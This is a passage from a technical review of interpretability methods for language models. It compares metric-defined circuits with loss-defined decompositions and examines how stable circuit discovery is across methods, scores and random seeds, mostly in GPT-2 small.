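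Zhang and colleagues tested how useful the length and direction of gradients are on their own. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they measured either the average squared length of its gradients over a set of prompts or how closely the gradients agreed in direction after scaling. Ranking heads by length did about as well as a random order. Ranking by agreement did no better than random for most circuit sizes on four of the six tasks shown. Their own method, which looks for a few directions that account for most of the variation between prompts, did about as well as EAP and its variants. So scaled gradients evidently contain useful information that checking their agreement can miss.

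### Three scores called "loss"

The gradients in that experiment came from what Zhang and colleagues call the task loss, which is based on a difference in logits or probabilities. Hanna and colleagues turn any metric into a loss by multiplying it by −1. In both cases, "loss" refers to a chosen metric. Conversely, Conmy and colleagues list an ordinary loss as the metric for a task in which a model completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". This metric is the negative log-probability of the right token, which is the cross-entropy loss on selected prompts.

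In methods without a chosen task, "loss" can refer to any of three scores. Each can be written as the KL divergence from a target distribution to the model's current output p. With the divergence in this direction, v is always p minus the target.

| Score | Target | v |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the true token | All probability on the token that came next (y) | p − y |
| Divergence from the model's own output | The trained model's output on the same input (p₀) | p − p₀ |
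| Divergence from a reference output | Some other chosen output (q) | p − q |

Only the cross-entropy measures whether the model is right. Suppose the token after the toy prompt is "John", which makes B harmful. Removing B lowers the cross-entropy by 1.41. But it raises the divergence from the model's own output by 0.32, and would do so whichever token came next.

The two are nevertheless closely connected. If removing a part changes the logits by δ, then exactly

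change in cross-entropy = (p₀ − y) · δ + KL(p₀, new output)

The first term is the linear estimate from the loss gradient, and the KL divergence is the remainder. With "Mary" as the right token, the two terms add up to 0.084 + 0.154 = 0.238 for part A and 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59 for part B. With "John" as the right token, the linear term for part B is −1.73, which outweighs the divergence.

At the end of training, the average loss gradient is close to zero. When the parameters change slightly, the linear terms therefore nearly cancel over the whole corpus, so the average rise in cross-entropy is close to the average KL divergence. This needn't hold for a large ablation or a selected set of prompts.

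### Why the model's own output gives no gradient

The divergence from the model's own output has a gradient of exactly zero at the trained weights W₀. The two distributions are the same there, so the divergence is 0. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this is its minimum, where the gradient must be zero. Syed and colleagues make the same argument about activations. The formula in the table also gives zero, since p − p₀ = 0 at W₀. This gradient is zero on every input, while the loss gradient cancels only on average.

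Methods that use this divergence therefore need something other than its gradient at W₀. One possibility is its curvature. For a small change δ in the logits, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ, where F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and δᵀ F δ is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit changes by the same amount, the variance is zero and the output probabilities stay the same. Removing A lowers the logits of both names by 2 and leaves the logit of "other" unchanged, so the variance is 4 × 0.958 × 0.042 = 0.16 and the estimated divergence is half that, 0.08. The true value is 0.154, because a change of 2 is too large for the approximation to be accurate. Weakening A by a tenth gives an estimate of 0.00081, which is close to the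 true value of 0.00086.

A small parameter change Δθ changes the logits by J Δθ, so the curvature with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ F J, the per-example Fisher matrix that NPEFF factorises. This matrix contains the same Jacobian as the gradients, but combines all the tokens instead of weighting them by a single vector v.

Another option is to make a change large enough that the divergence can be measured directly. ACDC does this by removing edges, and VPD does it by masking pieces of the weights. EAP-IG also moves away from the minimum, but it changes the input and takes gradients at the changed input.

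The remaining option, which L3D uses, is a different reference output. The gradient is then non-zero, but the choice of reference partly determines which parts appear important. If the reference gives all three tokens in the toy example equal probability, p − q is (0.51, −0.22, −0.29). Strengthening A by 1% then raises the divergence by about 0.006, and strengthening B by 1% raises it by about 0.007, so the two parts look almost equally important. If the reference instead swaps the probabilities of "Mary" and "John", p − q is (0.73, −0.73, 0). This is 0.73 times the vector for the logit difference, so A has no effect to first order, just as it would if the score were the logit difference.

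Chrisman and colleagues draw the reference at random from the model's outputs on other examples. On a varied corpus, such a reference would rarely differ only by swapping two names, so parts like A will usually get some credit. On a dataset containing only name sentences, references would often differ mainly in which name they favour, and the gradients would be much closer to those of the logit difference.

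## How stable is each result when its definition is held fixed?

A metric-defined circuit and a loss-defined component may imply different explanations of how a model does something. That difference means little if the results of two runs of the same method on the same model would differ just as much. So before comparing the two definitions, it helps to know how consistent the results are under each one.

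*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons repeated searches might give different results. Estimation error comes from things like a small sample of prompts, and more data reduces it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

### Two copies of one input

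The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X. To find a circuit, a researcher keeps some nodes, sets the others to 0 and looks at the output.

| Nodes kept | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
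| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, A alone and B alone each match the full network perfectly. They are the same size, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't settle which to pick. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that doesn't depend on their labels will rank them equally.

The last two columns add interventions on single nodes. Setting A to 1 makes the full network output 1 even when X is 0, but a circuit without A still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit without B in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes passes every test, so the circuit is unique again. These interventions were easy to choose because we knew where the redundancy was. Finding interventions that distinguish the candidate circuits in a large network is an open problem.

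Using the loss causes problems with this network too. Suppose the loss is the proportion of wrong outputs, and X is 1 half the time. Removing only A or only B leaves the loss at 0 because the other node still works. Ablating one node at a time therefore gives each a zero share of the loss, although removing both raises it to 0.5. The Shapley value would give each node 0.25.

If A and B are separate pieces, VPD's definition also has two equally good answers. When X is 1, at least one piece needs an importance of 1, or the masks could switch off both. Keeping either piece on makes the output 1 whatever happens to the other, and the importance penalty is the same for both choices.

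### Checking every candidate

When a search on a large model gives inconsistent results, the search may be at fault. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested all of its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR perfectly alone. Even within one of these circuits, the neurons could be read as logic gates in several ways that were all consistent with the activations.

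They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and each matched perfectly in several places in the network. So interventions restored a unique answer for A and B, but they don't always do so. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but the exhaustive search shows that the ambiguity comes from the criteria, not from a poor search.

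### Many circuits for the name task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask to keep as few edges as possible while the remaining subgraph still chose the right name, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. Two of the resulting subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46.

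Removed edges were set to zero, not to activations from similar sentences. The score was accuracy, which requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one, so a logit difference of 0.1 counts as much as one of 3.56. Both subgraphs can therefore pick the right name without matching the model's logit difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms are active when the model runs normally, but one of their results makes this less certain. Removing the smaller subgraph's edges from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the larger subgraph's 1,289 edges remained. The larger subgraph must either need some of the 96 shared edges or work only when much of the rest of the model is switched off.

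Searches can find different circuits even without the penalty for reusing edges. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the subgraphs averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Together they used 6,560 different edges, so each edge appeared in about three subgraphs on average. Only 20 edges appeared in all 20 subgraphs, but this is a strict test, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

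Other search methods also gave varying results. Changing the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer produced circuits that averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges common to all of them. EAP selected different edges when the researchers replaced only the names in the sentences.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how the score affects stability. They repeatedly ran Edge Pruning, which also trains a mask over edges, using either a loss on the task's answer or the KL divergence from the full model's output as the score.

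| Task | Score | Lowest overlap between two runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Task loss | 6% | 98.7% |
| Names | KL divergence | 34% | 97.0% |
| Python documentation | Task loss | 11% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 34% | 88.3% |

The circuits found with KL divergence were 1.6 to 2 times as large, but size alone can't explain the difference in overlap, because random circuits of their size would overlap by less than 6%. Matching the whole output evidently constrains the search more than getting one answer right. Even so, circuits with an overlap of 34% differ a lot.

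### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also examined the edges shared by their subgraphs for the name task. A set of 11 such edges reached over 90% accuracy by itself, which suggests that the subgraphs are less independent than their low overlap implies. Three of these edges reached 86.7%. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output.

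This route is surprising because head 10.7 is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found pushing against the right name. The edge into head 10.7 supplies only the information that the head moves. Nothing reaches the inputs that decide where it attends, so it must attend equally to every position so far. It probably lowers the logit of each name it reads, which would lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head lowers "Mary" relative to "John", so the three-edge circuit would be getting the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

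Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. As with A and B, ablating one at a time would make each edge look almost unimportant. Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable, even within the three-edge circuit, but their test kept all the model's other edges. Alone, the three edges form a single chain, so removing any one cuts the only path from input to output.

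Searches that excluded all three edges found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find accurate ones after the sentences were divided into two groups, according to whether the right name came first or second. Success on one group is weaker evidence that the edges are dispensable, because a subgraph could achieve it by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name is repeated.

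### Varying seven choices at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a conclusion about the name task depends on choices a competent researcher could defend. The study varied seven such choices in GPT-2 small: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the score, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. All the options came from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

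A fixed rule summarised each circuit by whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components. Two circuits picked at random had different summaries 73.2% of the time. The most common summary, for 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers and involved many components. The next most common, for 28%, was that it came mainly from late layers and involved few components. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their edges.

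Using the same score throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and leaving size out of the statement, reduced it to 27.1%. The disagreement between random circuits of the same sizes was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits contain some information about where the network performs the task.

The 73.2% figure overstates how unstable a single definition is. Changing the score or the ablation changes the definition of the task, and even when the score is fixed, the ablation and the corrupted prompts can still vary. Many of the circuits also performed poorly. A third of them had just 10 edges, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was close to 50%. There is little reason to expect circuits that can't do the task to give consistent explanations of how the model does it.

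Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, so low overlap might matter less than it seems. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts, as they should if they carry out the same computation. They agreed barely more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy, was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy was about 95%. The study covers one model and one task, so the amount of disagreement could be quite different elsewhere.

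### Pruning can exploit parts that cancel

Removing several parts together can leave the score unchanged even when removing any one of them would change it, as with the two cancelling pieces described earlier. With thousands of parts, a search can find combinations that produce almost any target score. Some of the many circuits for a task may therefore be artifacts of pruning rather than mechanisms the model uses.

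Researchers train weight-sparse transformers with most weights at zero to make them easier to interpret. One pruning test used a nonsense task, continuing prompts such as "when Leo went home," with "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. With only about 30 nodes, the pruned model gave these answers an average probability of over 95%. The sensible task of continuing with "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. A small circuit with a low loss therefore isn't good evidence that the original model contains a mechanism for the task.

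Pruning the same kind of model for a sensible task can also give circuits that behave differently on new prompts. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

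One response is to use harsher ablation tests. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned VPD's pieces to explain single predictions, such as "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The resulting circuits are defined by a metric, the prediction of one chosen token, but built from pieces defined by the training loss. When they pruned only to preserve the answer with all the other pieces reduced together, six pieces were enough. The same six also predicted "her" for "The lady lost her crown". But when an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to leave partly on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Pruning against such an optimiser from the start gave a circuit of 150 pieces.

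In a second case, the milder test misses a necessary part. The model gives the closing bracket in "< u , v >" a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention pieces in layer 1 from the full model reduces this to 0.015. Removing them from a circuit of 158 pieces leaves the probability near 1 under the milder test, but reduces it to 0.021 under the adversarial one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore doubt that subnetworks found by training masks without an adversarial test faithfully represent what a model does.

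Harsher tests can rule out circuits that depend on a chance cancellation, but they can't give a reason to prefer one redundant mechanism over another. In the network with A and B, for example, a circuit containing only A passes no matter what an adversary does to B. Accuracy under zero ablation doesn't show which of Chen and colleagues' subgraphs would pass an adversarial test.

### Do loss-defined components recur?

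VPD gives different pieces when it starts from a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues compared two decompositions by matching each piece in one to the piece in the other with the highest cosine similarity, then averaging those similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLP layers.

| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions V | 0.52 |
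| VPD, write directions U | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of pieces | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole pieces before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |

The value for whole pieces is lower because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the cosine between their write directions times the cosine between their read directions. If both of those cosines are 0.5, the pieces match at only 0.25. The 0.28 is far above the level before training, so the decompositions have something in common, but most pieces can't have a close counterpart in the other run. We also can't tell from an average whether a few pieces recur almost exactly.

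The two rows for transcoders suggest that the training target affects stability. Transcoders trained to match every layer's activations agree much more than those trained to match only the final output. Edge Pruning gave more consistent circuits when the target was the whole output rather than one correct answer. Both results fit the idea that a more demanding target leaves fewer solutions, though the methods and measures differ too much for a firm conclusion.

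Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. They think it quite possible that a network has many equally good decompositions and no single correct one. They would prefer consistent results, but they care more that the pieces are faithful to the model's computation. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a piece from one run may not be the only correct description of a mechanism.

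The number of pieces VPD uses is much more stable than the pieces themselves, and it barely changed when more were available. Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether pieces in the smallest decomposition had split into several in the largest, counting two pieces as a match if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 2.7% of the pieces had more than one match, compared with 57% of the units in a small transcoder matched against a larger one. But if many VPD pieces have no match at all in another run, few could have two. So the low percentage is weaker evidence against splitting than the stable number of pieces.

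Comparing pieces one by one may also underestimate how much two runs agree. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each direction's best cosine similarity with the other run is only 0.71, although both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Across 96 seeds, the unstable directions rarely reappeared individually, but the low-dimensional subspaces they spanned recurred. VPD decomposes weights, not activations, so it would need its own test. If its subspaces also recurred, a researcher could have more confidence in a group of pieces than in any one of them.

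The grouping also needs to be stable, and a small change in the grouping rule affected the scores in Mayner's tests on 20 decompositions of toy networks. Grouping by shared importance scored 0.99 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the known mechanisms and 0 is chance. When Mayner instead counted each piece as active or inactive, the score was 0.98 with an importance threshold of 0.1 but 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01. The high scores show that these decompositions recover much the same mechanisms when the correct answer is simple and known, although Mayner left out ten output matrices from the VPD networks because they failed a quality check.

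The comparisons between VPD runs varied the seed and the number of pieces, but not the sparsity penalty or the corpus. The corpus should matter because VPD favours separate pieces only when the model uses them on different inputs. If the corpus contained no emoticons, the penalties on importance would not favour keeping the six emoticon pieces separate. One could test this directly by decomposing one model on two corpora and checking whether the pieces used on both kinds of text matched.

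Gradient methods have fewer sources of randomness, because the model, the example and the score together determine the gradient. Results can still vary with the sample of examples, with L3D's random choice of reference outputs, and with the step that divides the gradients into components. Rosser's atoms depend on the sparsity penalty, since making it ten times larger left none active. Rosser's method, like a sparse autoencoder, learns a set of directions and uses only a few at a time, so its atoms may depend on the seed in a similar way. Repeating the factorisation on the same gradients with new seeds would measure this, and repeating it on a new sample of documents would show how much variation the data adds.

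## Do the two definitions find the same mechanisms?

A fair test would apply both definitions to the same model and the same units, such as the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. A researcher would rank the heads by their effect on a task score, rank them again by their role in the loss or output over ordinary text, and count how many are near the top of both lists.

The number of shared heads should be compared with chance and with how consistent each method's own results are. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 share 4.7 on average (26 × 26 / 144), so an overlap of five would be about what chance produces. Consistency matters because even Chen and colleagues' two accurate subgraphs for the name task shared only 4.1% of their edges.

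Zhang and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues, and Chrisman and colleagues report results relevant to whether the two definitions find the same mechanisms, but none of them tests this directly. They change only part of the definition, or change the units at the same time.

### Searching without corrupted prompts

Zhang and colleagues search for circuits without using a corrupted prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), takes 100 prompts for a task and rewrites each in five ways that keep the same answer, for example by starting a name sentence with "While" or putting the location first. It computes the gradient of a task score with respect to the parameters for each version, then averages the five gradients for each prompt. Averaging should preserve what the versions share and weaken the effects of particular wordings.

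SCA treats each layer's heads as one block and its MLP matrices as another, which gives 24 blocks. Within each block, singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in parameter space and orders them by how much of the gradients' total squared length lies along them. SCA keeps the fewest directions that cover 95% of the total. A unit's score is then

score = (agreement between the block's gradients) × (unit's share of the kept directions, per parameter)

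Suppose a block has two heads with one parameter each, and the gradients on three prompts are (4, 3), (8, 6) and (−4, −3). All three lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so SCA keeps only that direction. Squaring its entries gives the heads' shares, 0.64 and 0.36. The third gradient points the opposite way, so after each gradient is scaled to length 1, their average has length 1/3. Multiplying the shares by this length gives scores of 0.21 and 0.12.

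Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings on 12 tasks by replacing the top heads' activations with corrupted ones and measuring how quickly the task score fell. They compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and a version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence. In GPT-2 small, SCA did about as well as these methods on nine tasks, and on four of those it beat all three within the first ten heads. On the other three tasks, it needed 20 to 40 heads to remove 80% of the effect, while the EAP-IG versions needed 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, SCA did about as well as the other methods on six tasks, and the score fell more slowly on three. Its results were noisy on another task, and on the last two the measure was too unstable to compare any of the methods.

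For the name task, all of SCA's top ten heads and all of EAP-IG's in the main run were among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The average overlaps over three random seeds were slightly lower.

| Heads taken from the top of SCA's ranking | How many are among the 26 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 26 | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 17.7 | 9.0 |

SCA evidently finds the late part of the mechanism first. It placed the heads that copy the name at an average rank of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. It did much worse on the earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and expanding the selection from 26 heads to 50 added fewer than two of the known heads. SCA's average precision, which is higher when the known heads are nearer the top of the ranking, was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods. A random ranking would score about 0.18.

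SCA also compares tasks, and labels a unit as specific to one task if it is much more important for that task than for the others and works along different directions. Seven heads had this label for the name task, and six of them were among the 26, compared with 1.3 expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues consider this strong validation for an unsupervised method because the comparison did not target the name task. But the name sentences were one of the 12 tasks they supplied, and the gradients on those sentences were of the name task's own score. In Pythia-160M, the heads with this label had almost no effect on the name task.

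These results show that a search can find the main name heads without corrupted prompts, but not that a search based on the loss would find them, because SCA still takes the gradient of a logit difference or a difference in probabilities. The researcher still chooses which wrong name to compare with the correct one, and a head that raises both names equally still gets no credit. The rewritten prompts also seem to matter less than the method's emphasis on consistency would suggest, since average precision was 0.68 with two versions of each prompt and 0.65 with 15.

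The EAP baselines give a cleaner comparison between scores because EAP-IG and its KL version used the same heads, prompt pairs and replacement activations, and differed only in the score. Both had an average precision between 0.86 and 0.89, so scoring the whole output instead of two names barely changed how well the ranking recovered the known heads. The two methods could still have ranked the heads in different orders, though. Both also used contrastive pairs, so neither could assign importance to a head whose activation was the same for both prompts in a pair.

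### Letting the loss choose the behaviour

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use loss gradients to choose which behaviours to study. They group a model's predictions with the clustering method of Michaud and colleagues, then trace a circuit for each group. The circuits are made of features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder uses to describe a model's activations. They produced circuits for thousands of behaviours in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model without having to name a task first.

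A cluster contains single texts rather than pairs, so there are no corrupted activations to patch in. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero. They use the attribution patching formula, with the gradient averaged over ten steps between the feature's activation and zero. Because the texts don't match word for word, they sum each feature's effects across token positions before averaging over the texts.

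The pipeline uses no second prompt, so a feature that is equally active on every text can still get a large score. This avoids one of the main limitations of contrastive pairs. But the pipeline uses the loss gradients only to select the texts, and doesn't compare the parameters that made the gradients similar with the features in the resulting circuit. If a cluster grouped predictions that shared only an output token, the tracing step would still return a circuit.

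In a LessWrong post, David describes a failed attempt to replicate the tracing step in GPT-2 small. The project used gradients of the cross-entropy loss on five prompts, including "Copyright (C" and "Make America Great". If the resulting graph explained a prediction, the feature with the largest direct effect should at least have promoted the right token. It did for two prompts, where the top features promoted a closing bracket and the word "question". For "Make America Great", the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general.

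Tracing back from the two successful features didn't explain them either. David looked at the strongest input to each feature from three types of layer. Two of the three inputs were the same for both features, although the predictions have little in common. One of these shared inputs responded to casual exclamations, and the other had no clear meaning. We might expect this if features that contribute to nearly every prediction rank above the specific ones when there is no contrast to remove the general ones.

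David's own explanation is that the autoencoders describe each layer separately, while circuits need features that span layers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test the clustering step, and it used only a handful of prompts, too few to show how often the method fails. In an earlier check, the method did recover a feature for words beginning with C that a previous ablation study had found on the copyright prompt.

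### One behaviour across several heads

In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one head in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. A researcher working with heads would call it a previous-token head and add it to the circuit for any task that needs it. Their decomposition describes the same behaviour differently.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. VPD splits the matrices that compute queries and keys into pieces, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

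attention score = Σ (query piece's reading) × (match between the pieces at this distance) × (key piece's reading)

One pair, the query piece and the key piece that are important at more than 96% of positions, accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens. The two pieces match best at short distances in most of the layer's six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

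The heads mostly read different information from the recent tokens, so removing the previous-token head would cut off some of that information. Removing the query piece would stop the whole layer from attending to earlier tokens. A list of heads would have several entries for this behaviour, while VPD's list has one pair of pieces.

A single head can also take part in several behaviours. The same query piece works with another key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and together they make most of the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to nearby boundaries and others to distant ones. Other behaviours are concentrated in a few heads. For example, the query piece that helps detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems" has nearly all its weight in two heads, so a head-by-head circuit would match VPD's description much more closely.

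The differences in this example come from the units, so they don't show that a task score and the loss disagree. Changing the units can have a large effect even when the score stays the same. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues explained most of the model's behaviour with fewer than 100 features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Some of the features' advantage comes from extra nodes that hold whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, since each of these nodes contains far more information than one neuron.

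### The same pieces under a chosen score

To prune circuits for single predictions, such as "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues kept VPD's pieces but trained new importances to keep the cross-entropy low for one token at one position. VPD's own objective is to match the model's whole output at every position.

The change matters because a circuit can do well on the new score and badly on the old one. The intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With the 150 pieces in the circuit switched on and the others at random strengths, the probability rises to 0.999 and the cross-entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.001. However, the original model gave 41% of its probability to other tokens, and the circuit gives them only 0.1%. The KL divergence from the original output is therefore at least 2.2, which is a serious failure on VPD's usual score. Matching the model requires the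 pieces that keep those other tokens likely, even though these pieces lower the probability of "her".

One pathway in this circuit uses attention in layer 3 to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". Another uses an MLP in layer 2 to detect the verb "lost" and make pronouns more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same search on the prediction of "his" after "The prince lost" and found 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces in the first circuit, 95 appeared at the same position in the second. The shared pieces included the verb pathway but not the one for femaleness.

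These prompts are a contrastive pair. If a researcher patched between them and scored the logit of "her" minus the logit of "his", the femaleness pathway would have a large effect. The verb pathway would probably have little or none, because it raises both pronouns. The 55 pieces found only in the first circuit are therefore the ones a contrastive search would most likely find. The two sets wouldn't match exactly, because a piece can matter on both prompts and still have different activations on them. Some of the 55 may also reflect the search settings, since the second search used a weaker penalty on the number of pieces.

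### Machinery that is always on

The layer 3 attention in this example also depends on a piece of the key matrix that is important on almost every token. It helps the model look back at "princess" or "prince". VPD keeps this piece, but a contrastive search would probably miss it because the piece does much the same thing for both words.

SCA provides some evidence that such parts are common. It doesn't use a corrupted prompt, which would cancel them. It found nine "universal" heads in GPT-2 small that mattered in similar ways across the 12 tasks, all in the first three layers. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the residual stream to the directions associated with these heads, the logit difference rose on every task, by between 0.86 and 4.51. Restricting it to the directions from a random set of 22 units lowered the logit difference on 11 of the 12 tasks.

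On the name task the increase was 0.86, yet only one of the nine, head 0.1, is in the 26-head circuit. This fits the idea that contrastive prompts hide mechanisms that many tasks share. But the result did not replicate in Pythia-160M, where the universal heads were in later layers. Those heads clearly helped on only two tasks, both involving gender, and a random set of units did better on both. The labels are also sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it by a fifth changed the labels of 36 of the 168 units in GPT-2 small.

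A larger model shows a similar pattern. In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) ranked science questions by three measures of how useful they were for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, including how closely a question's gradient agreed with the gradient on validation data. They ran EAP-IG on the highest- and lowest-ranked questions for each measure, using the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one as the metric. The six circuits shared a backbone in the earliest and latest layers and differed mainly in the middle layers.

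They corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of the original questions. Noise changes almost every activation, so it doesn't cancel shared machinery the way swapping a single word does. For two of the measures, ablating the circuit for either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked questions erased at least 98% of the difference between high- and low-ranked questions. The shared backbone may cause much of this effect, but ablating it could also just damage the model's ability to answer questions.

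Methods without a named task don't automatically include this machinery either. L3D looks for directions that strongly affect some examples and barely affect others. Chrisman and colleagues leave open whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output, which they call "scaffolding". When they decomposed an attention block, L3D used one component on 41% of the inputs, although its settings allowed an average of about 10%. So L3D can find fairly general components, but its definition gives no clear reason to keep one that is active on every input.

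Whether to include scaffolding depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of why the model chose "her" over "his" can reasonably leave out a piece that does the same thing in both cases, but an explanation meant to predict what will happen after deleting that piece has to include it.

### Rare behaviours and parts that oppose the answer

A circuit for a rare behaviour may have no counterpart when the network is decomposed on ordinary text, because rare behaviours contribute little to the average loss. How much this matters depends on the method. VPD penalises a mismatch in the output each time the behaviour occurs, and it penalises the use of a piece just as often. If the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, both penalties fall by a factor of ten, so rarity alone is no reason to leave the piece out.

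Having too few examples can still be a problem. If one token in 100,000 comes from the relevant sentences, VPD's 13 billion training tokens would contain about 130,000 of them. Chrisman and colleagues trained L3D on 10,000 story fragments of 16 tokens each, which would contain only one or two. Failing to find the name circuit in that decomposition would be almost no evidence that the model lacks one. Failing to find it with 130,000 examples would be stronger evidence.

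Parts of a model that push against the right answer can cause the opposite kind of disagreement. Suppose a model is choosing between two names. Without one attention head, it gives its preferred name a probability of 99%, but that name is right only 95% of the time. The head lowers the probability to 95%.

| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference in favour of the preferred name | 4.6 | 2.9 |
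| Average loss when the preferred name is right 95% of the time | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Average loss when the preferred name is always right | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions by making them less confident. Researchers usually write task prompts with an unambiguous right answer, and on those the head looks harmful whether they measure the logit difference or the loss. Switching to the loss would show the head's benefit only if they also used text on which the model is sometimes wrong.

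Scoring a circuit by how well it matches the model's own output should keep the head on either kind of text, because removing the head changes the probabilities. But the search may still miss it. Zhang and colleagues note that KL divergence treats every shift in probability as equally bad, regardless of direction, and that EAP-IG with this score can leave out important parts that oppose the answer.

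### From random pairs to chosen ones

Chrisman and colleagues point out that a small change would turn L3D into a supervised method. A researcher could replace its random reference outputs with pairs chosen to isolate one behaviour, such as the princess and prince prompts, and decompose the resulting gradients. These would be close to the gradients of the logit difference between "her" and "his". Chrisman and colleagues also suggest comparing the outputs of two different models on the same input, but they didn't try either variation.

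Under the proposal, the two definitions seem to be ends of a range. At one end, the sentence pairs are fully random, and at the other they differ in one word. A researcher could also use pairs in between, such as random sentences about people or random sentences that end just before a pronoun. As the paired sentences become more alike, the gradients reflect less of the mechanisms that both sentences use and more of whatever distinguishes them.

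A researcher can also start from a task metric and move closer to the training loss by adding tasks. SCA labelled two heads in GPT-2 small as specialists in subject–verb agreement. Restricting the residual stream to their directions raised the logit difference by 0.53 to 0.80 on the three agreement tasks, but by 0.95 on a task about pronouns and 2.20 on one about gender stereotypes. The agreement tasks alone would have given no reason to doubt the label, but the wider set suggests that the heads do something more general, perhaps linking a word to the noun it depends on.

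## What does each kind of result entitle one to claim?

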